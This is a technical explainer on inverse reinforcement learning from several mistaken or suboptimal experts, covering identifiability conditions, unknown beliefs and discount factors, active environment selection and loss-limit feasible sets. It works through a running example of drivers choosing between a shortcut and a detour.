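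### Different roads or different beliefs?

In both papers, the experts act in different real environments and know them, like the out-of-town driver whose shortcut really is open 90% of the time, so neither paper is about false beliefs. The algebra still applies to mistaken experts if Tᵢ is replaced with the environment each expert believes in, because that is what the expert uses to compute values. But it is then harder for the learner to get what the equations require.

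The learner must first know the experts' beliefs. Cao and colleagues estimate the transition model by counting how often each action leads to each state. But if an expert is mistaken about the environment, as Driver One is, counts from that expert's log estimate only the true transition model, not the one the expert believes.

The learner also has to see what each expert does in every state. Cao and colleagues assume that the expert can get from any state to any other, and a soft-optimal expert eventually tries every action, so a long enough record covers every state. But a mistaken expert's plans may include states that nobody can reach. Suppose a driver thinks that a side road leads from the closed shortcut back to the detour, but the council built over it years ago. His plans for the side road affect how much he values the shortcut, but the learner can't observe what he would do there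 because he can never reach it.

Using estimated beliefs is risky even when the estimates are nearly right. Suppose both drivers believe q = 0.9 and have log-odds of +1, but the learner estimates their beliefs as 0.9 and 0.88. Because the drivers actually share the same belief, they provide only one equation, which is not enough to determine both G and c. But the learner's estimates produce two different equations, −0.1G + c = 1 and −0.12G + c = 1, whose solution is G = 0 and c = 1. The learner concludes that the drivers don't care whether the medicine arrives.

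Rolland and colleagues offer a safeguard against this, in which the learner computes the second-smallest singular value of the estimated system, which is zero when the rank is too low. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the real one, the rank condition holds whenever this singular value exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.5ε. Passing the test shows that the true system has a unique solution, but the learner's estimate of that solution can still be badly wrong. Cao and colleagues point out that if this singular value is small compared with the largest one, the system magnifies any error in the estimated policies.

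### How often are two experts enough?

Rolland and colleagues first checked the condition on 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions. The rank was 35 every time, which is the value the theorem requires (2 × 18 − 1). This was an easy case because random environments differ in almost every respect.

The next test used a grid of 100 squares. One expert's moves went to a random neighbouring square 40% of the time and the other's 20% of the time. This single difference was also enough for the learner to recover the true reward up to a constant. The test is more encouraging for learners who watch mistaken experts, since two people could easily disagree about how reliable their controls are.

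No number of experts is enough to identify the reward when the task contains an *exogenous* variable, one that changes on its own whatever anyone does. Suppose the variable is the weather, and the drivers enjoy sunny days. This adds the same amount to the value of every road, because no road leads to better weather, so their choices never reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward stays ambiguous even if the weather behaves differently in each expert's environment. The same is true if the drivers have different beliefs about tomorrow's weather, as long as none of them thinks he can influence it. A driver who wrongly believed that taking the detour brings sunshine would reveal whether he likes sunshine.

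Exogenous variables are common in economics, and one of the tests uses a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The firm's capital depends on its decisions, but its productivity changes independently of them. With 20 levels of each, there are 400 states, so the rank would have to be 799 to identify the reward up to a constant. For two firms whose productivity differs in volatility, the rank was only 552, even though there were 8,000 equations for 800 unknowns. The reward can therefore be changed in 247 independent ways, besides adding a constant, without changing what either firm does.

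The ambiguity disappeared when the form of the reward was more restricted. If the learner assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, only three weights were unknown. The corresponding rank was then 803 (2 × 400 + 3), and the learner recovered the weights exactly. Not even an additive constant remained unknown, since no combination of these three quantities is the same in every state. The clinic run is similarly easy because its reward has only two unknown numbers.

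### Knowing enough to act

A learner doesn't need to know the whole reward to act well in one particular environment. A learner that learns from two mistaken experts has to act well in the true environment, so the question is whether every reward that fits the experts leads to the right policy there.

Rolland and colleagues answer this by imagining a third expert who acts in the new environment. This expert adds one unknown per state, the expert's value for that state. If adding the expert's equations raises the rank by exactly |S|, the equations only determine those values and do not constrain the reward further. The learner therefore already knows enough about the reward to find the right policy in the new environment. If the rank rises by more, some reward fits the two real experts but gives the wrong policy there. The learner can check this from the transition models alone, so it need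 not find an expert whose beliefs are true.

The firm passes this test. The learner could not identify the firm's reward, but it could predict how the firm would invest when productivity was 15 times as volatile as in the more volatile of the two environments the learner had seen.

A grid with wind gave a similar result. The wind blows in a random direction at each step and pushes the expert one extra square, so it is an exogenous variable. Each expert faced a different mixture of winds. Adding experts reduced the ambiguity until there were four, and adding more did not reduce it further. With four, the learner could find the optimal policy for any other mixture of winds, using a reward that was visibly different from the true one. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number four comes from the number of wind directions.

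This is reassuring as long as the learner's choices don't affect the exogenous variable. A learner that never found out whether its drivers like sunshine can choose roads for them well, but not a town for them to live in, because some towns are sunnier than others.

### How many experts does an unknown belief require?

The conditions so far assume that the learner knows what every expert believes. If it doesn't, each new expert adds unknowns as well as information, and counting both shows whether adding experts can ever provide enough information to match the unknowns.

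In the task with ten states and four actions, each expert's policy supplies 30 numbers. The reward has 40 unknowns, or 39 if we ignore the constant. If each expert's belief has p unknown numbers, K experts supply 30K numbers to determine 39 + pK unknowns. The learner can succeed only if 30K is at least 39 + pK.

| Unknown numbers in each expert's belief | Smallest number of experts that passes the count |
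|---|---|
| 0 (the learner knows the belief) | 2 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 |
| 29 | 39 |
| 30 or more | No number is enough |

An unrestricted belief about this task has 360 unknown numbers, so each additional expert leaves the learner another 330 numbers short. If each expert's belief has only one unknown number, such as how much the expert overestimates the chance that a move works, two experts pass the count with 19 numbers to spare. Whether several experts can reveal more than one therefore depends on how much the learner can assume about the form of their mistakes, and adding experts cannot make up for the lack of such an assumption.

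The clinic run provides too little data to infer even one unknown per driver. Each driver supplies one number, the log-odds, and adds one unknown, the belief. G and c are also unknown, so the learner is always two numbers short, however many drivers it observes. For example, a delivery worth 20 and a detour cost of 3 fit both drivers if their beliefs are 0.9 and 0.8. A second driver still narrows the possibilities a little, because beliefs must lie between 0 and 1. If the learner knows that G = 10, observing Driver Two lowers the highest possible detour cost from 11 to 9.

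Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee success. Suppose 14 experts share one unrestricted belief. Together they supply 420 numbers, more than the 399 unknowns (39 for the reward and 360 for the belief). But the experts all behave identically, so the learner gets the same 30 numbers 14 times. Inference also failed in the firms example, which had ten times as many equations as unknowns.

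### Experts who look different distances ahead

Experts can also differ in how much they care about the future, even if they share an environment and have correct beliefs about it. Rolland and colleagues show that a learner who knows the discount factors of two such experts can recover the reward if the actions differ enough in where they lead. This condition is fairly mild. Specifically, for any quantity that varies from state to state, there must be some state where the choice of action changes its expected next value. The grid of 100 squares satisfied this condition, but a task with weather does not, because the expert's actions don't affect the weather.

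Usually the learner doesn't know the discount factors. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study experts who share the same reward but have different, unknown discount factors, one per expert. In one of their examples, from intensive care, they suggest that doctors who take patients off a ventilator sooner than others put more weight on immediate changes in the patient's condition.

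The learner can check whether a single reward fits all the experts for any guess at their discount factors. Yao and colleagues tried the possible guesses in steps of 0.01 in three small tasks, each with three soft-optimal experts. In all three tasks, a fitting reward existed only when every discount factor was right. The experts' behaviour therefore revealed both the reward and how patient each expert was.

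With only two experts in the simplest of these tasks, every pair of discount factors tested had a reward that fitted perfectly, but about 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks. The learner could not have detected this, even though two experts also meet the counting condition here. With the third expert, the wrong discount factors contradicted the data, just as the second driver's behavior contradicted the assumption that everyone knows the road.

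This is the best evidence so far that several experts can make up for not knowing something about each of them, but it comes from tiny tasks in which the learner knew every policy exactly. With real data no guess fits perfectly, so Yao and colleagues' algorithm accepts an approximate match, and they acknowledge that this lets in more solutions than the theory allows. In the simplest task, the reward it learnt had an average error of 0.21 on new tasks, compared with 0.009 for a related algorithm that assumes optimal experts, even though the theoretical guarantees are stronger in the soft-optimal case. They also prove that the reward and discount factors that maximise the likelihood of the observed behaviour, with later steps discounted, don't always reproduce that behaviour.

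A discount factor is a single number between 0 and 1, so a learner can try every value. An unknown belief would be harder to deal with, unless it could also be described by a single number.

### Choosing what to watch

A learner can infer people's rewards faster if it chooses the environments in which it watches them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed this for experts who are always optimal. They argue that some ambiguity, such as an unknown constant or scale, is only a matter of units, and that the rest exists only because the learner hasn't yet seen the right environment.

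Suppose the learner can set how often the shortcut is open, and a driver with the usual reward always knows the setting and never makes a mistake. He takes the detour at 50% and 75%, but the shortcut at 87.5%. By halving the interval each time, the learner approaches 80%, where the two roads are equally good, and infers that the penalty for the detour is a fifth of the value of a delivery. It can't learn more than this ratio, since the driver would make the same choices if a delivery were worth 20 and the detour penalty were 4.

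Amin and Singh extend this to any number of states, assuming that the learner can set every transition probability. The learner first finds the best state through a knockout tournament. It pairs up the states and, in each one, lets the expert choose between staying and moving to the paired state. Each round halves the number of candidates, and a similar tournament finds the worst state. Then, in all the other states at once, the expert chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The learner finds each state's value by adjusting the odds until the expert is indifferent. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error the learner accepts.

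Few learners can rearrange the world like this. If the learner has to choose from a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh suggest always choosing the one guaranteed to rule out the most remaining rewards. This rule needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy. They tested it on 100-square mazes where the learner could add walls. One square was worth 10 to the expert, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best single-maze method misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5 on average.

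A learner that acts on someone's behalf often can't choose its tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person and a learner who face a series of tasks. Each task adds its own known reward to what the person always cares about, such as safety or courtesy. The learner proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε.

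The learner keeps an ellipsoid of rewards that are still possible and acts on the one at its centre. Each demonstration cuts the ellipsoid through the centre and removes the half that disagrees with what the person did. The learner draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half. Every mistake shrinks the region by at least a fixed factor, so the number of mistakes is limited, even if someone picks the tasks to cause as many as possible. For ten states, rewards between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 860. A learner that could choose its own tasks would need four demonstrations to find every reward to that accuracy. Amin and colleagues show that much of this gap is unavoidable, because the worst-case number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to the number of states.

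The limit on mistakes doesn't mean that the learner finds out the true reward. If the tasks are all alike, it copies the first demonstration and never surprises the person again. Avoiding surprises is a sensible standard for a helper, but it depends on the person being right. If the learner takes the detour when driving for Driver One, he thinks the shortcut would have been better and demonstrates it. These demonstrations continue until the learner makes the same mistake as he does, and each one pushes it towards rewards that favour the shortcut, so it can eventually discard the true reward.

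### Which environment next?

The learner needs a different rule when experts are soft-optimal, because a single demonstration never rules out a reward completely. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provides such a rule for a learner that can choose among a fixed set of environments before each batch of demonstrations.

The rule uses a matrix H that records how much the learner has found out so far about each direction in the space of rewards. In the clinic run, Driver One's trips provide a lot of information about c − 0.1G and none about G alone. Each environment P has a similar matrix H(P) for what a further batch would add. The learner picks the environment with the largest *information gain*,

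g(P) = ‖H^(−1/2) H(P) H^(−1/2)‖

This is the largest ratio of new information to old in any direction. It is high when an environment reveals something the learner knows little about. The ratio also limits how badly the learnt reward can perform in P, so the learner chooses the environment where its reward is least reliable. The matrices depend on the unknown reward, so the learner first cycles through all the environments until it has a rough estimate of that reward.

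After this start, the reward lost in the worst environment of the set shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. The rate depends on how many directions of the reward the set can reveal, not on how many environments it contains, so redundant environments don't slow the decline once the learner has tried them all. In an environment outside the set, the learner may lose an additional amount of reward that never shrinks, because that environment may depend on a part of the reward that no environment in the set reveals.

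A learner can use the same reasoning to choose which driver to observe when all the drivers use the same road. Suppose the learner has 1,000 trips by Driver One and can observe 1,000 more by another driver, who has the same reward and whose belief the learner knows.

| The other driver's belief | Standard error of the estimated value of a delivery |
|---|---|
| 0.88 | 4.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 |
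| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 |

A driver who nearly agrees with Driver One adds hardly anything, because the learner gets almost the same equation again. A driver who strongly disagrees takes the shortcut so rarely that the learner can't estimate his log-odds well from 1,000 trips. Among these drivers, the best choice is someone who believes the shortcut is open 60% of the time.

In experiments on random tasks with ten environments to choose from, all methods did about equally well if the environments revealed the same things about the reward. The rule helped most when some environments were much more distinctive than others. For such a set, the researchers tested the rewards learnt from 100 demonstrations in 1,000 new environments. The loss in the worst of them was 0.126 for a learner that used the rule from the beginning and 0.136 for one that used it after trying every environment once.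 It was 0.196 for a learner that kept taking the environments in turn and 0.244 for one that stayed in a single environment.

In another test, the learner chose among 100 mazes. When it used the rule from the beginning, skipping the initial round, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The theory doesn't cover this version. The version with the initial round caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal moves at random, which shows that all the squares within reach are equally good.

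### Choosing roads for a driver who misjudges them

Being able to choose the environments does not protect the learner from an expert's false beliefs. Suppose the learner watches Driver One on several roads whose shortcuts are open more or less often, and assumes that he always knows the odds. On the clinic road, he believes the shortcut is open with probability 0.9, but the true probability is 0.5. The learner's inference then depends on his beliefs about the other roads.

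| How Driver One judges each shortcut | Value of a delivery that the learner infers | Detour cost that the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| He overestimates the chance that it is open by 0.4 | 10 | 6 |
| He thinks that it is open 90% of the time, whatever the truth | 0 | 1 |
| He thinks that the risk of a closure is a fifth of what it is | 2 | 2 |

The top row applies only to roads where the shortcut is open at most 60% of the time, since his belief would otherwise exceed 1. In every row, a single wrong reward fits all the roads perfectly, so the learner finds no contradiction that would reveal the mistake. The trips on the clinic road alone left some ambiguity that might have made the learner cautious, but the new trips remove it. A mistake that varied less regularly from road to road would at least produce a contradiction.

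An appendix to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends its guarantee to experts who don't quite fit the model, such as a person who is slightly mistaken about the task's objective or more random than the learner assumes. The guarantee then includes an extra error proportional to the reward the expert loses, and more demonstrations don't remove this error. Neither example involves a false belief about the effects of actions, and the guarantee still requires that a reward close to the true one explain the expert's behaviour. The rewards in the table are far from Driver One's true reward, so the guarantee would cover him only if his optimism were much milder.

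## What do experts reveal when only a limit on their mistakes is known?

A learner can also skip modelling the experts' beliefs and assume only that each expert loses at most a stated amount of reward in the true environment. It then rules out every reward function under which some expert would have lost more than that. It treats losses from false beliefs, carelessness and lack of skill the same way, so it doesn't have to find out that Driver One misjudges the shortcut.

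### Intervals for the detour cost

Suppose the learner knows that a delivery is worth 10. At the true odds, the shortcut is worth 5 and the detour is worth 10 − c, where c is the detour's cost. A driver who always takes the shortcut therefore loses 5 − c per trip if c is below 5, and nothing otherwise. If the learner knows that this driver loses at most 3 per trip, then c is at least 2. A second driver always takes the detour and loses nothing, so c is at most 5. The detour is at least as good as the shortcut for every c from 2 to 5, so the learner knows which road to take without knowing what either driver believed.

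Drivers One and Two reveal less because each uses both roads. Driver One loses 2.19 per trip and Driver Two loses 0.81, so limits of 2.5 and 1 are correct but slightly loose.

| Whom the learner watches | Limit on the loss per trip | Detour costs that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| A driver who always takes the shortcut | 3 | 2 or more |
| A driver who always takes the detour | 0 | 5 or less |
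| Driver One | 2.5 | 1.6 to 14.3 |
| Driver Two | 1 | 1.3 to 6.4 |
| Drivers One and Two | 2.5 and 1 | 1.6 to 6.4 |

The last range includes costs above 5, for which the shortcut would be better. But the learner loses at most 1.4 per trip if it takes the detour and could lose 3.4 if it takes the shortcut, so a cautious learner takes the detour. The learner that assumed Driver One knew the odds took the shortcut instead.

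The limits have to be right, though. If the learner wrongly assumes that the first driver in the table loses at most 1, it infers that c is at least 4, which excludes the true cost of 2. Adding the second driver leaves costs from 4 to 5. The learner still takes the detour on the clinic road, but if the council improves the shortcut so that it is open 70% of the time, the learner wrongly switches to it, as the learner that watched Driver Two did.

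More data would not expose this mistake. When the learner wrongly assumed that both drivers knew the odds, their trips contradicted each other. That can't happen here, because a cost of 5 makes the two roads equally good. No driver loses anything under that cost, so it satisfies every limit, even a wrong one. Limits that are too tight narrow the range towards 5, which makes the learner's estimate look more precise.

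### Adding mistaken experts to an optimal one

In *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) studied what known limits on some experts' mistakes add when the learner also observes an optimal expert. In their example, a racing company has data from professionals, test drivers and young talents. The company mostly wants to understand the professionals, but it has a rough idea of how much worse the others are.

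Any reward that fits an optimal expert has two parts. One is reward shaping, which the expert's behaviour leaves open. The other is a penalty ζ(s,a) for each action that the optimal expert never takes, equal to how much worse that action is than the best one. The optimal expert's behaviour shows that these penalties are not negative, but it doesn't show how large they are. A mistaken expert who takes some of the penalised actions can supply an upper limit. If he loses at most ξ from any starting state, then

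Σ N(s) Σ π(a|s) ζ(s,a) ≤ ξ

N(s) is the expected number of times the mistaken expert visits state s, with later visits discounted. The inner sum covers the actions that the optimal expert never takes in s, and π(a|s) is the mistaken expert's probability of taking each one. The left-hand side is therefore his expected total penalty. On the clinic run, the only penalty is 5 − c, for taking the shortcut. The driver who always takes it incurs this penalty once per trip, so again 5 − c ≤ 3.

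In states where the suboptimal expert acts as the optimal one does, the inner sum is zero and he adds no information. For an action he takes, the penalty can be at most ξ divided by how often he takes it. He is therefore most informative when he acts very differently from the optimal expert but performs nearly as well. He also adds nothing if his limit ξ is as large as the most that anyone could lose, which is 1/(1 − γ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

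Poiani and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, the optimal expert takes action A1 and the other expert takes A2. Both actions lead to the second state, where the experts behave identically. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal expert shows only that A1 earns at least as much as A2, which leaves half of the possible pairs of rewards. A limit of 0.5 on the other expert's loss means that A1 earns at most 0.5 more than A2, which rules out a quarter of the remaining pairs. A limit of 0.1 would instead rule out 81% of them.

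If the learner instead knows that an expert loses *at least* some amount, the penalties have a lower limit, and very bad experts reveal the most. If the driver who always takes the shortcut loses at least 1, the detour costs at most 4, so the learner can rule out that the two roads are equally good.

Knowing exact losses is better still. Poiani and colleagues show that the learner can then recover every penalty if the mistaken experts never vary their choices, always differ from the optimal expert and between them take every action the optimal expert avoids. On the clinic run, exact losses work even without an optimal expert. Driver One's loss of 2.19 fits a detour cost of 2 or 13.2, and Driver Two's loss of 0.81 fits 2 or 6.1, so the cost must be 2. But it's hard to imagine how a learner would get these figures without already knowing the reward.

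### Mistakes that are rare are expensive to use

So far the learner has known exactly how often each expert takes each action. Poiani and colleagues also ask how many observations it needs if it has to estimate this. Their learner can pick any state and action, and each time it sees where the action leads and what every expert would do in that state. To estimate the set of possible rewards to within ε, with at most a probability p of failing, the number of observations must grow at least in proportion to

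S A (S + log(1/p)) / (ε² (1 − γ)²)

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The same number applies when there is only an optimal expert, so extra experts never make the estimate cheaper.

They can make it dearer. Suppose a driver takes a certain road on 1% of trips and loses at most 0.001 per trip. The road is then at most 0.1 worse than the best one. If the learner overestimates the driver's use of the road at 2%, it infers a limit of 0.05, half the right figure. Small errors about rare actions thus cause large errors in the penalties. In the hardest cases Poiani and colleagues construct, the number of observations is at least proportional to

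q² S log(1/p) / (ε² π_min)

Here π_min is the probability of the rarest action that any mistaken expert takes, and q is the largest limit divided by π_min. The result requires q to be below 1, and within that range, halving π_min multiplies the number of samples needed by eight. Sampling every state and action equally often is close to as efficient as any method can be when q is at most 1. For larger q, there is still a gap between the number of samples this method needs and the number proven necessary.

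### When nobody is optimal

Neither Driver One nor Driver Two is optimal, and many tasks have no optimal expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only the limit on each expert's loss. The learner keeps the rewards under which every expert loses no more than their limit. The paper requires each reward's values to be nonnegative and add up to 1, because otherwise the learner could satisfy any limit by shrinking the reward.

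Each new expert can only remove rewards from the set of possible ones, and removes at least one if and only if the limit on his loss is smaller than the loss he would have under some reward still in the set. Suppose the learner has narrowed the detour cost to between 1 and 5, and a new driver takes each road half the time. At a cost of 1 he would lose 2 per trip, so a limit of 2 or more adds nothing. His actual loss is 1.5, so a limit below 1.5 would exclude the true cost. A limit of at least 1.5 but below 2 is correct and rules out some costs. A limit of exactly 1.5 rules out the most, raising the lowest possible cost from 1 to 2.

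Kim and colleagues give a simpler test that requires only the experts' behaviour. It uses a reward that totals 1, split equally among the n different state–action pairs that earlier experts tried, with nothing for any other pair. This reward fits all the earlier experts perfectly. A new expert who spends a share α of his time on other pairs would lose α/n under it, so he rules it out if the limit on his mistakes is below α/n. With 100 pairs tried and half his time spent on new ones, the limit would have to be below 0.005. That is less strict than it looks, because the rewards themselves are small.

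Kim and colleagues measure how close this gets to the truth with the gap, which is the most that the truly optimal policy would lose under any reward the learner has not ruled out. With exact limits for Drivers One and Two, the highest remaining detour cost is 6.1. Always taking the detour would lose 1.1 under that cost, so the gap is 1.1.

They prove two guarantees, both of which assume that the limits are correct. The first is for experts who are good:

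gap ≤ ‖d − d*‖ + ε

Here d* is how often the optimal policy visits each state and takes each action there, and d is the same for any mixture of the experts, such as one that picks an expert at random for each trip. ε is the average of the experts' limits, weighted by their shares in the mixture. The mixture loses at most ε under any remaining reward, and replacing it with the optimal policy changes the total by at most the distance between d and d*. The gap is therefore small if some mixture is nearly optimal and its ε is small. This does not hold for the likelihood and ranking methods that Kim and colleagues compare with theirs.

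The second guarantee is more surprising because it allows every expert to be bad. Take a wrong reward r̃, under which the optimal policy would lose more than δ. To rule it out, the learner needs one expert and one reward r' that fits the optimal policy. Under r', the expert's loss must be within δ of his limit. Moving from r' to r̃ must also improve the optimal policy's total by more than it improves the expert's. The expert's loss under r̃ is the sum of three things:

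- what the optimal policy loses under r̃
- what the optimal policy gains on the expert in the move from r' to r̃
- what the expert loses under r'

Suppose an expert's limit is 0.5 and he loses 0.45 under r', while the optimal policy loses 0.1 under r̃. Then he loses more than 0.55 under r̃. This exceeds his limit, so the learner can discard r̃. If every wrong reward has an expert who rules it out this way, the gap is at most δ. For any δ above zero, a finite number of experts is enough, provided the condition also covers rewards under which the loss is exactly δ.

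Experts who are bad in different ways can do this, but only if the limits on their mistakes are nearly exact and the task allows their mistakes to differ. A single junction doesn't allow that. The highest possible detour cost stays at 6.1 however many drivers share Driver Two's habits, and only a driver who makes fewer mistakes lowers it. The driver with true beliefs, who loses 0.14 per trip, would lower it to 5.15.

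### Choosing a reward from those that remain

The learner may not know what the experts want even when the gap is zero. A reward that is the same everywhere satisfies every upper limit, so it always remains possible, just as a detour cost of 5 did.

Kim and colleagues suggest several ways of avoiding such empty answers. The learner can consider only rewards under which actions that no expert took are worse than the best ones by some margin. If it knows that one expert outperforms another by a certain amount, it can add that as a condition. It can also pick the reward under which the experts' average advantage over a baseline policy known to be bad is largest. This baseline can be a random policy if no better one is available.

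This last rule fails on the clinic run because Drivers One and Two, on average, behave exactly like a coin toss. Every detour cost therefore gives the experts and the random baseline the same score, so the rule can't choose a detour cost. Random driving is not a bad baseline here, since the drivers also lose 1.5 per trip on average. A learner that relies on this rule has to know that its experts are better than the baseline at what they are trying to do, which is an assumption about what they want.

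The limits raise a similar difficulty, because they are amounts of a reward that the learner has yet to discover. A racing company can measure how many seconds a young driver loses per lap, but if lap time were all that mattered, it would have no reward to infer. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and gradually tightening them while checking how well the result performs on held-out data and how badly it violates the conditions. The second check cannot detect limits that are too tight, because an empty reward violates none of them. The first check requires an independent way to tell good behaviour from bad.

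### Tests with experts who don't know all their options

In Kim and colleagues' first experiment, simulated experts make mistakes because they have false beliefs. They cross a grid of 400 squares towards one corner. The grid has 20 portals, each of which takes an expert to another square. Each expert knows only some of the portals. At the others, it moves as it would on the best route across a grid without portals. The learner knows the whole grid and sees 100 journeys of 40 steps from each expert. It uses the same limit on mistakes, 0.1, for every expert, so it doesn't need to know which experts know more portals.

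In one version, the first expert knows one portal, the second knows two, and so on up to an expert who knows all 20. In the other, each expert knows just one portal, different from the others'. The comparison method is maximum entropy IRL, which fits a single reward that makes all the experts' choices likely under a soft-optimal model. The table shows how much the optimal policy loses under the learnt reward, averaged over 20 random grids.

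| Experts | Method | Loss with one expert | Loss with 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more portals than the last | Limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows more portals than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows matter most, because every expert in them is far from knowing the whole grid. For each portal, 19 of the 20 experts walk past it. Maximum entropy IRL treats their behaviour as evidence against using the portal, and adding more experts of the same kind hardly helps. Using limits on the experts' mistakes doesn't give the majority this weight. A reward that favours using a portal is acceptable as long as the experts who ignore the portal don't lose more under it than their limits allow.

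An empty reward would get a perfect score of zero on this measure. The learner can't have scored well that way, because its selection rule excludes rewards that treat the experts and the baseline alike. But a low loss still doesn't show that the learnt reward would lead a new agent to the right routes.

The second experiment avoids this problem. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic questions. Each answer is a chain of one to five calls to tools that add, subtract, multiply, divide or raise to a power. Five simulated experts each know one tool and write "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers then tested how often the model gave a correct answer a higher score than the same answer with one wrong tool. A model that had learnt nothing would be right 50% of the time.

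Given limits on the experts' mistakes, the model succeeded 63.7% of the time after training on one expert and 75.2% after training on all five. It averaged 70.2% across the different numbers of experts, compared with 32.3% for maximum entropy IRL. Maximum entropy IRL did worse than chance, presumably because, for any given tool, four of the five experts write "unknown" where it belongs.

The comparison slightly favors the method with limits, because that method was also given an example of a bad answer, a baseline in which every tool was "unknown". Real experts who don't know a tool would probably use another one with confidence, and no baseline would reveal that so clearly. The results do show that experts with separate gaps in their knowledge can jointly teach a task that none of them can do, but they are weaker evidence about experts who all share a gap.

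### Rewards that almost fit

Lazzati and colleagues criticize feasible sets for two reasons, which apply whether the expert is optimal or makes mistakes within a known limit. The sets contain infinitely many rewards, so no program can list them all. Learning a set can also take too many observations when the task has many states.

The proof uses a task much like this one. Every day a courier arrives at one of 1,000 junctions, chosen at random. At every junction, turning left is worth θ, an unknown number between −1 and 1, and turning right is worth 0. If an optimal courier always turns left, θ could be anything from 0 to 1. If he turns right at just one junction, θ must be 0. A learner that skips a single junction cannot tell which of these cases holds, so it has to check all 1,000 even though θ is the only unknown in the reward.

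Lazzati and colleagues prove the same for suboptimal experts, but there the result is less worrying than it sounds, because a realistic limit on mistakes makes the answer less sensitive to a single observation. If the courier may lose up to 0.1 and always turns left, any θ from −0.1 to 1 fits. One right turn changes the lower end to −0.1001. The sets differ, which is enough for the proof, but the difference would matter to few learners.

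Lazzati and colleagues propose a measure called *reward compatibility*, which scores a reward by how much the expert would lose under it instead of sorting rewards into those that fit and those that don't. Suppose someone chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One candidate reward gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. Another gives 1 to the cake and 0 to everything else. Neither makes the muffin the best choice, so an optimal expert's feasible set excludes both, but the first clearly fits the choice better. The loss is 0.01 under the first and 1 under the second. If the expert is suboptimal and the learner knows a range for the loss, the score is the distance between the loss under the candidate reward and that range.

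For the driver who always takes the shortcut and loses at most 3, a detour cost of 1.9 misses the range by 0.1 and a cost of 0 misses it by 2. The learner then accepts every reward whose score is within some threshold. If the learner has only an upper limit on the loss, this is the same as raising that limit by the threshold. If the learner had wrongly set the limit at 1, the true cost would miss the range by 2, and a threshold of 2 would let the learner accept it.

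A program can check one candidate reward at a time, which is a practical advantage. CATY-IRL, the algorithm that Lazzati and colleagues propose, first explores the environment to estimate the most that anyone could earn under the candidate reward. It then subtracts the average that the expert's recorded behaviour earns under that reward. For ten candidates with rewards between 0 and 1 in a one-step task like the courier's, about 1,300 recorded choices are enough to estimate the expert's average under every candidate to within 0.05, with a probability of 97.5%. This number doesn't depend on how many junctions there are. In tasks where a limited number of features describes both the rewards and the transitions, the amount of exploration needed depends on the number of features rather than the number of states. The same amount is needed for optimal and suboptimal experts.

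Exploration is essential because a loss is measured against the best alternative. If every driver in the log takes the shortcut, the log may not show where the detour leads. Lazzati and colleagues prove that even an unlimited log can leave the score undetermined in such cases. They suggest calculating the best and worst scores consistent with what the log covers. A learner that uses limits can ignore what the experts believed, but it needs good information about the true environment, including the parts the experts avoided.

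### From a false belief to a limit

If the learner knows roughly how wrong an expert's beliefs are, it can try to work out a limit on how much reward the expert could lose by acting on them. This is easy on the clinic run. A driver who shares Driver One's belief overrates only the shortcut, by 4. If he makes no random errors, he can't lose more than 4 by choosing the shortcut, so 5 − c ≤ 4 and the detour's penalty, c, is at least 1. The learner would get the same answer by using the belief directly, since such a driver takes the shortcut only if 9 ≥ 10 − c.

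For longer tasks, a standard result called the *simulation lemma* bounds how much a policy's value can differ between two environments. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the expert's believed probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most δ in total, for any state and action. A δ of 0.1 means that the expert puts up to 5% of the probability in the wrong place. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the lemma's bound as γδ/(2(1 − γ)²), where γ is the discount factor.

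An expert who plans perfectly with false beliefs may underrate the best policy by this much and overrate his own by as much again. His loss in the true environment is therefore at most

γδ / (1 − γ)²

This bound has the same form as Viano and colleagues' bound for a learner that moves to a new environment. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1 it equals 9, and the largest possible loss is 10, so the learner has found out almost nothing. Poiani and colleagues use a version twice as large, which gives 18 and rules out no reward. Their formula for an expert who discounts the future at 0.8 instead of 0.9 gives 10, which also covers the entire range, although a bound of 5 is enough when no reward is negative.

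The problem is that the bound grows quadratically with 1/(1 − γ), as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. This quantity is roughly the number of steps that matter to the expert. Lobel and Parr show that part of the growth is an artefact of the usual proof, which counts another 5% of the probability as misplaced at every step, so the total reaches 100% after 20 steps and keeps growing. In fact, at least 95% of the probability that is still in the right place stays there at each step, so at least 36% remains there after 20 steps.

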